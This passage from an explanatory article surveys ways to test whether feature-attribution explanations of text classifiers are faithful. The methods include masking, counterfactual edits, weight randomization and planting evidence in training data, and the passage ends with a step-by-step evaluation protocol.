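To check whether the edited texts were unusual for the models, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh counted how many were less probable than 99% of the original texts. For the general-purpose model and tokens chosen by KernelSHAP, 98.5% of texts with mask tokens fell below this threshold, compared with 1.7% of texts from the same editor. For the fine-tuned model, both figures were below 1%. Mask tokens may still be harmful there, because fine-tuning can also make a model worse at recognizing unusual text.

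The main weakness is that the editor adds evidence for another label. In "The film was very good", replacing "very" with "not" may change the predicted label, even if the classifier ignored "very". The method therefore shows where a small edit can change the prediction, which is not always where the original evidence was.

### Randomized weights and planted evidence

Randomizing some of the model's weights, as Pham and colleagues did, takes much less computation. This control can rule out a method whose scores hardly change, but passing is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a program that produced new random scores every time would also pass.

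Planting evidence in the training data lets the analyst check an explanation against a known answer. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) inserts artificial word patterns into real training texts so that the patterns predict the label, then tests whether attribution methods rank those words highly. Some settings that researchers had dismissed as inferior found these words better than the settings they had preferred.

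Madsen and colleagues consider this the most valid of the earlier approaches they review, but they warn that a model may behave very differently on texts without the planted words. A strong artificial signal is probably easier to find than weak evidence spread over a paragraph. An analyst can make the test more realistic by planting redundant words and pairs of words that work only together, as Brom did.

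### A protocol for practitioners

These steps combine the cheaper checks:

1. Choose two kinds of replacement for hidden tokens, such as mask tokens and words from other texts. Record the predictions on the full text and on a fully masked text of the same length with each replacement. If the full and masked predictions are nearly equal, report that and don't normalize.
2. Before looking at the scores, decide what share of tokens to test, for example 20%. Track the label that the model predicted, not the correct one.
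3. Hide the top tokens, then hide all the others instead. Report the raw probabilities along with normalized comprehensiveness and sufficiency.
4. Do the same with 100 random sets of the same size. If the top tokens form blocks, use random blocks of the same lengths.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the second replacement. If the two disagree, report both results. For one text, the whole comparison takes 407 runs.
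6. Once for each classifier and attribution method, randomize the output layer and check that the scores change. If important decisions depend on the explanations, also train a copy with planted evidence.
7. For individual cases that matter, rewrite the highlighted passage by hand in a natural way and see whether the prediction changes.
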